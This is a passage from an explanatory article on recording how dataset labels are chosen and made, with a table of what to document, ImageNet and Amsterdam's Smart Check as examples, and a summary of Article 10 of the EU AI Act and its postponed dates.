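Outsiders can make these comparisons only if the dataset's makers record what they did. Högberg and colleagues recommend building on *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2021 proposal by Timnit Gebru and others for a standard set of questions about a dataset's purpose, collection and limitations. They would add questions about how other choices could have changed the results, and about the conditions a new setting must meet before anyone reuses the labels there. For the choices discussed so far, a useful record would include the following:

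| Choice | What to record |
|---|---|
| Target | The construct, the proxy and what the proxy is known to leave out |
| Question | The exact wording, the layout and all the instructions |
| Annotators | Who they were, how they were recruited and paid, and whom the team excluded and why |
| Answers | Each person's answer before merging, including "unknown" |
| Processing | The merging rule, discarded items and any changes to the data |
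| Use | The intended purpose, unsuitable uses and the effect of other reasonable choices |

With such a record, users of the mushroom data could have separated the species of unknown edibility from the poisonous ones.

The available examples suggest that practice falls well short of this. ImageNet, a very widely used collection of labelled photographs, relied on about 49,000 workers in 167 countries. Högberg and colleagues find that the documentation for its most popular version gives too little information about the sources, sampling, categories or annotators for others to judge whether the dataset suits their needs. An accompanying paper gives more detail but doesn't discuss how the dataset would have differed under other choices. Högberg and colleagues add that there is still no standard way to document the limitations of crowdsourced labels. These are prominent cases, not a survey, so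 they don't show how common the problem is.

Public registers can also be incomplete. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register lists three assessments of the model's impact and an end date of September 2023, but the start date is blank.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law will make some of this record-keeping compulsory. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so a new Smart Check would probably count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include filtering forum comments.

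Paragraph 2 requires developers to manage their data in a way that suits the system's purpose. This includes design choices, the origin of the data, and preparation such as annotation and labelling. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. They must formulate their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". For example, a developer who used medical costs to stand for health need would have to formulate the assumption that costs reflect need.

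Paragraph 3 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Errors in value-laden labels can be identified only against a stated standard. If an investigator labels an honest mistake on a form "investigation-worthy", nobody can say whether the label is an error until the city has defined the term.

The Act also requires technical documentation describing the labelling procedures and what the system is designed to optimise. Developers must keep it available for the authorities but don't have to publish it. These duties should reduce inattention inside companies and public bodies. They do less to reduce imposition, because Article 10 doesn't require developers to test a system on rival ground truths or to consult the people it will be used to assess.

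An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess benefit claims, Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.
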